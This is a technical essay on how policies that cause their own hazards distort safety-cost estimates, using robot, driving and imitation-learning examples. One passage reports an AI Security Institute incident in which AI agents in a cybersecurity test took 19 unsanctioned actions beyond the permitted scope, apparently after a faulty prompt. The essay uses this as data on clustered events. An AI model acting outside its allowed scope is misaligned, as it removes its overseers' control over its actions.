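Crash records for ordinary cars are consistent with recoveries that cause new hazards. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared police-reported crash rates for the same car models with and without these systems in 22 US states. Cars with a warning system and emergency braking that worked at higher speeds ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often, but other vehicles hit them from behind 20% more often. If these cars would have had 100 crashes of each type without the systems, they would have 50 and 120 with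 them. Assuming that the second number stayed at 100 would overstate the benefit as 50 fewer crashes instead of 30. Sudden braking is a plausible cause of the increase, though crash rates alone can't establish this. The increase isn't inevitable, since warnings alone and a low-speed braking system reduced both types of crash.

This feedback can also distort a method for comparing drivers when their mileage is unknown. The method uses the number of times a car was struck as a substitute for its exposure to traffic. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, applies it to US crash reports on driverless cars. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck from behind, while the ratio for human drivers was one to one. Jang notes that if abrupt braking made driverless cars more likely to be struck, the ratio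 would exaggerate their advantage. One possible sign of this would be an unusually large share of driverless cars standing still when struck from behind, but Jang found that 52% were stationary, compared with 65% of human-driven cars.

Finally, a policy can change how others behave. Warehouse workers who learn that the robot always stops may start stepping in front of it without looking, so better braking would lead to more hazards. Road safety research has found similar reactions. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, a systematic review, combined 16 studies and found that rear-end crashes rose by 19% with the cameras (95% confidence interval 9% to 31%). A likely reason is that some drivers brake hard to avoid a fine and the drivers behind them aren't ready. Scanlon and colleagues cite Flannagan and colleagues (2019), who found that drivers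 who weren't using their phones were more likely to do something else distracting, which cancelled part of the expected safety gain.

This last route is the hardest to test before deployment. A simulator with the real floor plan can reveal busy aisles and thin margins, and longer trials can reveal chains of hazards. But simulated workers get used to the robot only if someone has programmed them to, and real workers may take months to get used to it.

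### Hazards that a policy avoids

The same feedback can also reduce risk. Suppose a third version of the robot brakes no better than the original but avoids the busy aisles and slows before corners, so it has only 0.5 entries per episode.

| Policy | Entries per episode | Failure probability per entry | Fixed-frequency estimate | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
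| Better braking, more hazards | 8 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Same braking, fewer hazards | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |

A designer who relied on the fixed-frequency estimates would choose the second policy over the third, although the second causes eight times as many collisions. The estimate for the third policy is too high because it assumes two entries per episode, no matter how many the policy avoids.

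Avoidance appears to matter a great deal in automated driving. Waymo (2021) simulated its car in reconstructions of real crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The car completely avoided 82% of these crashes, in most cases without hard braking or other urgent manoeuvres. Waymo (2022) reported that in a follow-up study the car prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable fatal collisions without urgent evasive action. In both cases, the company was testing its own product. The other drivers' behaviour came from the reconstructions, so the results don't cover any new reactions that the car might provoke.

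In that follow-up study, Scanlon and colleagues examined the 16 cases in which the Waymo car did enter a conflict. They compared it with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is always watching the conflict, and gave this model the Waymo car's speed and other driving behaviour up to the start of the conflict. The Waymo car prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and the model driver prevented 10. This is a sound way to compare two conditional costs because both drivers enter identical conflicts, but a difference of two in 16 cases is weak evidence that one driver is better. By design, the comparison excludes any benefit from staying out of conflicts. So does the testing method that Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe for Waymo's cars, because each test is a conflict that another road user has started and that requires urgent action. Such tests measure $G$, and estimating $N$ and $\mu$ requires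 separate evidence.

### The same number of hazards, but harder ones

Counting a new policy's hazard entries isn't always enough, because the entries can become more dangerous while their number stays constant. In a second invented example, the original robot enters the hazard set twice per episode, usually in open aisles, where it sees people early, but sometimes at blind corners. Retraining again halves the failure probability for each kind of entry, and the robot still makes two entries per episode, but it now takes a route with more corners.

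| Kind of entry | Entries, old policy | Failure probability, old | Entries, new policy | Failure probability, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open aisle | 1.6 | 0.00025 | 0.8 | 0.000125 |
| Blind corner | 0.4 | 0.004 | 1.2 | 0.002 |
| All entries | 2 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.00125 |

The old policy causes 0.002 collisions per episode. A fixed-frequency estimate for the new policy gives 1.6 × 0.000125 + 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.001, but the new policy actually causes 0.8 × 0.000125 + 1.2 × 0.002 = 0.0025, a quarter over the budget. The average failure probability per entry rose even though the robot became safer in both kinds of situation, because three fifths of its entries now happen at corners, up from one fifth.

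The reverse can make a careful policy look more dangerous if it is judged by failures per hazard. If the original robot learned to avoid 1.5 of its 1.6 open-aisle entries and otherwise drove as before, its cost would fall from 0.002 to about 0.0016. But its failure probability per entry would more than triple, to 0.00325, because most of the remaining entries would be at corners.

Since the state includes the step number, changing the timing of hazards also changes their mix. A robot that moves its deliveries to just before a shift change, when the aisles are full, may have as many hazard entries as before but less room to swerve in each.

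The mix of accidents is easier to observe than the mix of entries, but it also depends on how often entries at each state lead to accidents. The share of accidents that come from entries at $h$ is $\mu(h)G(h)$ divided by the sum of this product over all states. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on how he defined a reportable crash and weighted the human data. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. Driverless cars may get into fewer of these situations or handle them better. As Jang points out, the shares also don't show whether the cars crash more or less often overall.

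### When hazards come in clusters

The expected number of entries per episode, $N$, doesn't determine how many episodes have at least one. If entries occur independently at a steady average rate, the number per episode follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of at least one is $1 - e^{-N}$. When one hazard makes another more likely, the same number of entries occurs in fewer episodes.

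The fast robot and the swerving robot both average 8 entries per episode. If the fast robot's entries are independent, it has at least one in 99.97% of its episodes. If the swerving robot's two original hazards are independent and all the others follow from them, it has at least one in 86%. The difference is proportionally larger when hazards are rare. With an average of 0.2 entries per episode, independent hazards would affect 18% of episodes, while chains averaging four entries would affect 5%.

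If the conditional costs are equal, clustering does not change $J$, because expected costs add whether or not the events are independent. But it makes $N$ harder to estimate. After 100 episodes, the standard error is about 0.3 for the fast robot and 0.75 for the swerving one. The conditional costs may also become unequal, for example if the brakes are still hot from the last emergency and make the next entry more dangerous. The entry split is then exact only if the state includes brake temperature.

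In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published counts that show the same pattern. Its *Incident Report* covers a test in which agents built on seven AI models worked on a computer security exercise in 122 runs. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning actions outside the permitted scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. The average across all runs was 19/122, or about 0.16 actions per run. Estimating from that average alone with a Poisson model gives 122 × (1 − $e^{-0.156}$), or about 18 affected runs (14%), but only 10 (8%) were affected.

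This doesn't prove that one action led to another. Differences between the models could produce the same pattern, since 17 of the actions came from the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the remaining 44 runs had none. But even a Poisson distribution with a separate mean for each model predicts about 16 affected runs, compared with the actual 10. For Mythos 5 alone, it predicts about 14. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that there were nine.

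Differences between tasks may explain more. AISI used two simulated networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. An unusually hard task could then lead to several actions in the same run without any of them making the next more likely. The total also depends on how AISI divided up continuous activity. AISI says the 19 cases were not separate incidents and came mostly from one agent's sustained activity. An analyst who counted a new hazard entry only after the agent had returned to permitted behaviour might have recorded far fewer.

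## Exact ways to split the cost of a policy

Several splits besides the entry split are exact for a policy that causes its own hazards. They differ in how much an analyst can keep from the old policy instead of measuring again. One of them looks so much like the entry split that mixing the two can double the estimated cost.

### Counting visits to states and actions

The occupancy measure gives the simplest exact split, $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. It holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the terms depend on each other. The cost $c(s,a)$ of an action in a given state doesn't depend on the policy, so for a new policy $\pi'$ only the visit counts change:

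$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \left[\rho_{\pi'}(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)\right] c(s,a)$$

The designers can keep every measured $c(s,a)$, but they have to recompute all the visit counts because the balance equations link the counts to each other.

The constrained problem is linear in these visit counts but not in the policy's action probabilities. Suppose the robot reaches a loading bay only by turning left at two junctions in a row, and turns left at each with probability $x$. It gets to the bay with probability $x^2$, so the cost incurred there is quadratic in $x$. But the same cost is simply proportional to the number of visits to the bay. The balance equations are linear in the visit counts too. A solver can therefore find the best visit counts first and derive the policy from them afterwards. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the conversion:

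$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')}$$

If a policy never visits a state, its actions there can be anything. *Linear programming formulation* refers readers to Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs for a detailed treatment.

A limit on hazard entries fits into the same programme. Let $e(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$, outside the hazard set, takes the system directly into it. Inside the hazard set and at the last step of an episode, $e$ is zero. With undiscounted visit counts, the entry frequency is then

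$$N(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, e(s,a)$$

This has the same form as the expected cost, with $e$ in place of $c$, so a limit on $N$ adds one more linear constraint.

In an invented example, the robot makes 20 deliveries per shift and can take a busy or a quiet aisle for each. The busy aisle saves one minute.

| Route | Hazard entries per trip | Failures per entry | Failures per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
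| Busy aisle | 0.25 | 0.0006 | 0.00015 |
| Quiet aisle | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |

With $x$ trips through the busy aisle per shift, the expected cost is 0.001 + 0.0001$x$ and the expected number of hazard entries is 1 + 0.2$x$. The budget of 0.002 allows 10 busy trips, which bring the expected entries to 3. If the designers also limit expected entries to 2 per shift, the robot can make only 5 busy trips, and its expected cost falls to 0.0015. The conversion formula then gives a policy that takes the busy aisle with probability 5/20 = 0.25.

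A linear programme has a dual, a second programme that computes a multiplier for each limit. The multiplier is the reward gained per unit by relaxing that limit slightly. Here, permitting one more hazard entry would allow five more busy trips, so the multiplier for the limit on hazard entries is five minutes. The multiplier for the cost budget is zero because the robot isn't using the whole budget. Altman proved that, under suitable conditions, the two programmes have the same optimal value.

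*Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Chen and Fan, 2021) limits the visits to each state separately. In one of its examples, electric vehicles drive around Manhattan, and each charging station can take only a limited number of them. An ordinary cost budget is a special case, since it limits a weighted sum of the visits. A designer could use such a budget to limit the visits to one state by giving only that state a cost of 1, but to limit every state she would need a separate cost function for each.

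With continuous states the programme has infinitely many unknowns, so Qin and colleagues solve it indirectly. They train a policy, estimate how often it visits each state, raise a penalty wherever the visits exceed the limit, and repeat with the new penalties until the policy meets the limits. They prove that the method converges to a nearly optimal policy even if each round of training is imperfect. The method needs only sampled experience, whereas the earlier *Duality between density function and value function* (2019) formulated such limits for systems with an explicit model of their dynamics.

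A limit on visits doesn't by itself control the number of hazard entries, because ten steps in the hazard set could be two entries of five steps or ten entries of one step. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) allows costs on transitions, so the designers can count entries by attaching a cost to each transition from outside the hazard set to inside it. They could also add a flag to the state that is set when the previous step was outside the hazard set, and put a limit on visits to hazard states where the flag is set.

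### Counting only the first entry

Another exact split uses only the first hazard entry of each episode. Let $f_\pi(h)$ be the probability that the first entry happens at state $h$, and let $V_\pi(h)$ be the cost-to-go, the expected cost from that moment to the end of the episode. If episodes start outside the hazard set and nothing outside it has a cost, then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_h f_\pi(h)\, V_\pi(h)$$

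An episode with no entry has no cost. An episode has at most one first entry, so each costly episode belongs to exactly one $h$, and the cost-to-go includes all the cost from that entry onward.

Wulfe, Hartong-Redden and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk*, rely on the same kind of exclusivity to estimate the probability that a car will crash within the next 10 to 20 seconds. They simulate highway traffic and end each run at the car's first collision. Each run then has at most one collision, so the probabilities of a collision at each step add up to the probability of a crash. If runs continued after a collision, the sum would be the expected number of collisions.

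The first-entry split and the entry split are easy to confuse. In an invented example, an episode has a first hazard entry with probability 0.5, and after each hazard another follows with probability 0.5. Each hazard costs 0.01 on average until the system leaves the hazard set. The expected number of entries is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, and the cost-to-go from any entry is 0.01 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.02.

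| Calculation | Number of entries | Cost assigned to each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry split | 1 (all entries) | 0.01, until the system leaves the hazard set | 0.01 |
| First-entry split | 0.5 (first entries) | 0.02, until the episode ends | 0.01 |
| All entries with cost-to-go | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| First entries with cost until exit | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Multiplying all entries by the cost-to-go counts later hazards more than once. In an episode with three hazards, the cost of the third counts three times because it is part of the cost-to-go from each hazard. The overestimate grows with the probability of re-entry. If that probability were 0.75 instead of 0.5, the result would be four times the true cost.

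This mistake is easy to make because reinforcement learning programs often already learn the cost-to-go to decide which actions to discourage. An engineer who added up the learned values at every hazard entry in the robot's logs would get the doubled figure. Ignoring re-entries underestimates the cost, as the last row shows, and this is worse because it makes the system look safer than it is.

A new policy usually changes both $f$ and $V$. But if it acts exactly like the old policy outside the hazard set, the probabilities of first entry stay the same, because the two policies act identically until then. Suppose new brakes reduce the cost per hazard from 0.01 to 0.006 but raise the probability of re-entry to 0.8. The cost-to-go becomes 0.006/(1 − 0.8) = 0.03, and with the old first-entry probability the correct expected cost is 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015. A fixed-frequency estimate would give 1 ×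 0.006 = 0.006, which leaves out the rise in the expected number of entries from 1 to 2.5.

The disadvantage is that each simulator trial must run to the end of the shift, instead of stopping after about 5 steps when the robot is out of danger. If the robot's 2 entries per 1,000 steps occur independently at a steady rate, the average trial lasts about 660 steps, and reaching ten expected failures takes about 2.8 million steps. That is less than a 50% reduction from the 5 million steps needed when testing whole episodes.

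Longer trials also depend more on the driver. Wulfe and colleagues simulated 70,000 vehicle trajectories 100 times each and looked at which features correlated with rear-end collisions. Driver-behaviour features, such as aggressiveness, became more informative relative to the others as the forecast reached further ahead. This suggests that a cost-to-go measured under an old policy goes out of date sooner than a cost measured over a few seconds of emergency braking.

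### Reaching failure through nested levels

A failure usually comes at the end of a series of increasingly dangerous situations. For the robot, level 1 could be a person within its stopping distance, level 2 a person within half that distance, and level 3 a collision. Each level lies inside the one before. If $B_k$ is the event that the system reaches level $k$ at some point in the episode, and level $m$ is failure, then

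$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(B_m) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(B_1) \prod_{k=2}^{m} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(B_k \mid B_{k-1})$$

The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, because the system can't reach a level without reaching the previous one. It still holds if the system reaches all three levels in the same step, as when a person steps out from behind a shelf and straight into the robot. The product is the probability of at least one failure, which equals the expected cost if a failure costs 1 and ends the episode.

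*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) notes that each conditional event is more probable than the failure itself and so is easier to observe. Several sampling methods use the product for this reason, including the one that *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (2016) applies to aircraft.

The conditional probabilities depend on how the system reached the previous level. Let $\eta_{k-1}(h)$ be the fraction of first arrivals at level $k-1$ that happen in state $h$. Then

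$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(B_k \mid B_{k-1}) = \sum_h \eta_{k-1}(h)\, \Pr\nolimits_\pi(B_k \mid \text{first arrival at level } k-1 \text{ in } h)$$

The level a simulated path has reached isn't enough to predict what it will do next, so *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) records the time and the full state at each crossing. In *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016), each level has several parts, and the chance of reaching the next level depends on which part the path has entered.

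In another invented example, the robot comes within stopping distance of someone in 80% of its shifts. In 5% of those shifts it reaches half that distance (level 2), and 5% of these end in a collision. The failure probability is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002. The last factor is an average over two kinds of arrival at level 2. A person facing the robot usually steps aside, so the collision probability is 0.02. It is 0.32 when the person's back is turned. Under the old policy, the person is facing the robot in 90% of these arrivals and turned away in 10%, which gives 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.05.

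The designers then train a policy that gets this close half as often, so the second factor falls to 0.025. But the new policy tends to follow people down the aisles, and the person is turned away in half of the cases where it gets this close. The last factor therefore rises to 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.17, and the failure probability is 0.8 × 0.025 × 0.17 = 0.0034. Using the old value of 0.05 for the last factor would have given a failure probability of 0.001.

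The designers have to recompute every factor from the first level at which a new policy behaves differently. A new emergency brake that acts only within half the stopping distance leaves the first two factors and the arrivals at level 2 unchanged, so they can restart their trials from old arrivals at that level. They must run each trial until a collision or the end of the shift, because the robot might avoid one person and hit another later.

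### Comparing a new policy with an old one

If the designers already know the old policy's cost, they may need only the difference. The performance difference lemma, from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gives it exactly. It uses the cost-to-go $V_\pi(s)$, now for any state, and the same quantity $Q_\pi(s,a)$ for the case where the next action is $a$ and the old policy takes over afterwards. The cost advantage of an action is

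$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

The name comes from problems with rewards. For a cost, a positive advantage is bad, because it means that the action adds expected cost compared with leaving the choice to the old policy. The lemma states that

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_{\pi'}(s,a)\, A_\pi(s,a)$$

We can see why by tracking a forecast of the total cost while the new policy runs. The forecast is the cost so far plus the expected remaining cost if the old policy took over now. It starts, on average, at $J(\pi)$. When the new policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, the forecast changes by $A_\pi(s,a)$ on average. At the end of the episode, it equals the actual cost, which averages $J(\pi')$. The difference in expected cost between the two policies is therefore the expected sum of these changes. With discounting, the change at step $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$, which $\rho_{\pi'}$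 already includes.

Kakade and Langford write the sum as an average over visits, divided by $1-\gamma$, and multiply all values by $1-\gamma$. Achiam and colleagues use the same formula without rescaling the values. The version above does not divide by $1-\gamma$ because $\rho_{\pi'}$ contains discounted visit counts, which already add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

We can check the lemma on the retrained robot, which enters the hazard set 8 times per episode instead of 2 but brakes better, so its failure probability per entry fell from 0.001 to 0.0005. We assume that it chooses a route 20 times per shift, that each new choice adds 0.3 entries on average, and that the way it brakes has no effect on what happens after it leaves the hazard set. At the old policy's cost of 0.001 per entry, the route choices add 20 × 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.006. Better braking saves 0.0005 at each of the new policy's 8 entries,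 or 0.004. The net increase of 0.002 matches the rise in cost from 0.002 to 0.004.

If the designers have no visit counts for the new policy, they can use the old ones. The route choices happen 20 times per shift under both policies, so their contribution stays the same, but the braking contribution is now calculated from only 2 entries.

| Forecast for the new policy | Change from routes | Change from braking | Forecast cost |
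|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-frequency estimate | 0 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| Old advantages, old visits | +0.006 | −0.001 | 0.007 |
| Old advantages, new visits (exact) | +0.006 | −0.004 | 0.004 |

Even with old visits, the advantages include the danger that the fixed-frequency estimate leaves out, because the cost-to-go covers the hazards that a route choice leads to. The forecast is too high here, but it can also be too low. Suppose the old policy never uses the warehouse's upper floor, where its driving would be no more dangerous than on the lower one. The new policy goes there 10 times a shift and drives carelessly, adding 0.0003 to the expected cost each time, so the true cost rises by 0.003. The forecast with old visits doesn't change, because going upstairs has an advantage of zero and the careless driving happens in states with no old visits. Kakade and Langford call this problem a "measure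 mismatch".

To use the exact formula, the designers must run the new policy and record which states it visits, but they can reuse the old policy's advantages. They don't need to wait for the new policy to have a collision, which helps greatly when collisions are rare. However, they must know the old policy's advantages accurately, even in states the old policy may hardly ever have visited.

### Bounding the error from old visits

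Achiam and colleagues allow for the wrong visit counts by adding a penalty. Let $D(s)$ be the distance between the two policies in state $s$, defined as half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, and let $\bar{D}$ be its average over the old policy's discounted visits. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. Then

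$$J(\pi') \le J(\pi) + \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s)\,\pi'(a \mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a) + \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar{D}$$

where $\rho_\pi(s)$ is the old policy's number of visits to $s$. Nearly everything on the right can come from old data and the new policy's action probabilities. The exception is $\varepsilon$, which covers even the states that the old policy never visits.

As an invented example, take a discount factor of 0.99, a largest advantage of 0.001 and an average policy distance of 0.01. This distance means, roughly, that the new policy picks a different action in one step out of 100. The penalty is

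$$\frac{2 \times 0.99 \times 0.001}{0.01^2} \times 0.01 = 0.198$$

This is about a hundred times the robot's budget of 0.002. For the penalty alone to fit within the budget, the new policy could differ from the old one in only about one step in 10,000.

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, here 100, reflects the number of steps over which errors add up. The other arises because a single different action can take the system to different states for the rest of the episode. Achiam and colleagues prove that the absolute differences between the old and new distributions of visits, summed over all states, total at most $2\gamma\bar{D}/(1-\gamma)$. In the example this limit is 1.98, just below the maximum possible sum of 2, which occurs when the two policies have no states in common. Although the policies agree in 99 steps out of 100, the bound therefore allows them to visit almost entirely different states.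 With a discount factor of 0.995, which Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments, the same $\varepsilon$ and $\bar{D}$ give a penalty of about 0.8, though the error can't exceed 0.4 even with no states in common.

Kakade and Langford had already proved a bound for a narrower case, in which the new policy follows the old one except on a fixed fraction of steps, chosen at random. With a fraction of 0.01 and the same largest advantage, the penalty is about 0.1, or fifty times the budget. They add that one can construct a two-state example in which the bound is exact, so better algebra alone can't tighten it for such updates. A tighter guarantee requires knowing something about the system, for example that a wrong turn takes the robot only a few steps away from its usual route.

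Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties are "quite steep" for discount factors close to 1 and would permit only small updates. Their algorithm, also called Constrained Policy Optimization, drops the penalty. It instead requires the cost forecast based on the old policy's visits to stay within the budget, and it limits how far the policy can move in one update. They still prove a worst-case bound, but with the discount factor and update limit from their experiments, the bound allows the cost to exceed the budget by about 5,600 times $\varepsilon$.

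The algorithm did far better than that in practice. When it trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or to collect apples without touching bombs, the cost stayed close to the budget. Adding the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps to the cost almost completely offset the algorithm's approximation errors. The prediction came from a model that was updated in every round of training, so it followed the changing policy.

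These results don't carry over easily to rare failures. The budgets in the experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10 per episode, so each round of training produced plenty of costly events. The largest rounds had 100,000 steps, which would be 100 shifts for the warehouse robot. A policy that exactly meets the budget of 0.002 collisions per shift would average 0.2 collisions per round. Most rounds would have no collisions and a measured cost of zero, even if the policy's true cost were twice the budget.

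## How training can produce a policy that meets more hazards

Training can make a policy enter hazards more often through error or through incentive. With error, a small mistake takes the policy into situations its training data didn't cover, where it makes more mistakes. With incentive, the training objective gives a better score to policies that enter more hazards, even if nobody intended this. More data and more accurate learning usually reduce errors, but they can also make a policy better at exploiting an incentive.

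### One mistake leads to another

A controller can learn by imitating an expert, as the networks in the simulated reactor did. The warehouse robot's designers could use behaviour cloning, which would mean recording a skilled human driver and training a policy to predict her action from the state. A good driver stays in the middle of the aisle, so the recordings contain few states in which the robot is about to scrape a shelf. If the policy steers slightly too far to one side, it reaches states for which it has no examples, and its next action is more likely to be wrong.

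To see how much this can cost, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert at step $t$, measured on the expert's states. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities over an episode of $T$ steps, and suppose that a step costs at most 1. Until its first error, the policy visits the same states as the expert, so the first error happens at step $t$ with a probability of at most $\varepsilon_t$. In the worst case, every step from then on costs 1, which adds up to $T-t+1$. Writing $\pi^*$ for the expert's policy, we get

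$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t = T^2 \varepsilon$$

As an invented example, a robot makes errors at an average rate of 0.0001 per step in an episode of 100 steps. If each error costs 1 and the robot recovers at the next step, the expected extra cost is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. If the robot never recovers and errors are equally likely at every step, the expected extra cost is about 0.0001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 0.5. It reaches the bound of 1 when all the errors happen at the first step, because the robot then goes wrong in 1% of episodes and incurs a cost of 100 in each. Doubling the episode length would raise the expected extra cost to 0.02 for a robot that recovers at the next step, but it would raise the bound to 4.

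Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell restate it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and point to an imitation problem where the extra cost does grow with the square of the episode length. An engineer who measured the error rate on the expert's recordings and multiplied it by 100 steps would forecast an extra cost of 0.01, which could be too low by a factor of 100. This forecast is much like a fixed-frequency estimate, since it combines the new policy's behaviour with the situations the expert encountered.

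### Training on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that collects examples in the states that the learner itself reaches. In the first round, the expert drives and the program trains a policy on the recordings. In each later round, the latest policy drives, and the expert labels every state the policy visits with the action she would have taken. The program adds these examples to the earlier ones and trains a new policy on all of them. At the end, the designers keep the policy that does best in validation.

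The expert can also do some of the driving in the early rounds, when a poor policy might waste time in states a better one would never reach. However, Ross and colleagues found that letting the policy drive alone from the second round onward often works best.

How much DAgger helps depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a policy has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on its *own* states, then

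$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

This follows from the performance difference lemma, with the expert as the old policy. The policy makes $T\varepsilon$ errors per episode on average, and each has a cost advantage of at most $u$. If the expert could get the invented robot back to the middle of the aisle at an extra cost of 3, the bound would be 3 × 100 × 0.0001 = 0.03. If the robot gets wedged under a shelf and even the expert can't free it, $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound again grows quadratically in $T$.

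DAgger requires an expert to label thousands of unfamiliar states and someone to run unfinished policies. For a robot that works near people, running those policies probably requires a simulator or a supervisor with a stop button. A supervisor who stops the robot early also prevents it from reaching the states where it most needs examples.

### When the growth disappears, and when it gets worse

The bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask instead how the cost depends on the number of expert episodes. They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by $\log(1/q)$ if it gave probability $q$ to the action that the expert took. In terms of cost, their result for a deterministic expert is

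$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of expert episodes, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $R$ is the most that one episode can cost. If a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, $R$ is 1 and the bound doesn't depend on the episode length at all. If every step can cost 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows linearly.

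The proof avoids the quadratic growth by comparing the policies over whole episodes. Two policies follow the same path until they first disagree, so the probability that they disagree somewhere in an episode is the same whichever one chooses the actions. If that probability is low on the expert's episodes, it is equally low on the learner's. With the logarithmic loss, it has an upper bound that depends on the number of expert episodes but not on their length.

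The result assumes that the candidate policies include the expert's own and that one set of parameters governs all the steps. The quadratic growth returns if each step has a separate rule and a cost, and it can also return if the expert acts at random. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the imitator's shortfall didn't grow with episode length.

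Even a bound that does not depend on episode length can require a lot of data. Suppose the designers choose among only 110 candidate policies and want 99% confidence that the robot causes at most 0.001 more collisions per shift than the expert. The logarithm is then about 10, so the guarantee requires 8 × 10 / 0.001 = 80,000 recorded shifts, though fewer may be enough in practice.

Continuous actions make the problem worse. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so the policy almost never matches the expert's angle exactly and will disagree with the expert somewhere in nearly every episode. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the learner's error can grow exponentially with episode length. For example, a deviation of 1 millimetre that grew by 10% per step would reach nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

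This can happen even in a system that is stable by itself, where the effects of a disturbance die out. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. Each expert's steering keeps its own system stable but destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would be a poor imitation of either expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well on the recordings therefore destabilises one of the systems. In a simulation of such a case, ordinary behaviour cloning ended up with larger errors than random steering.

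Several remedies remain possible despite the proof. Simchowitz and colleagues got smaller errors with a diffusion policy, a generative model that can randomise differently in different states, and still smaller errors when the policy committed to 4 or 8 actions at a time. They also prove that plain behaviour cloning works if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread out enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops two of these remedies, committing to several actions at once and making the demonstrations more exploratory. The robot's human driver could provide exploratory demonstrations by sometimes steering off course on purpose and then correcting.

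### Recorded roads and simulated driving

Many papers on automated driving report performance both on an expert's states and on the states a policy reaches itself, so the two can be compared. A planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path for a recorded scene, and the recording continues unchanged whatever it proposes. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, so each scene depends on its earlier actions, including its errors, as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out.

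Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that the two tests can give nearly opposite rankings. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, with 15-second scenarios scored from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Kind | Open loop | Closed loop, other cars replay the recording | Closed loop, other cars react |
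|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |

PDM-Open is a small network that takes only the route's centre line and the car's recent motion as input. It predicted the human driver's path better than any other planner in the table. When driving in one of the scenarios, it was extrapolating its own errors after half a second, and it eventually left the road. In a version without the centre line, adding the car's past motion raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the closed-loop score with reacting traffic from 51 to 38. A plausible reason is that a recorded car's past motion reflects good driving, while the planner's own past motion includes its mistakes.

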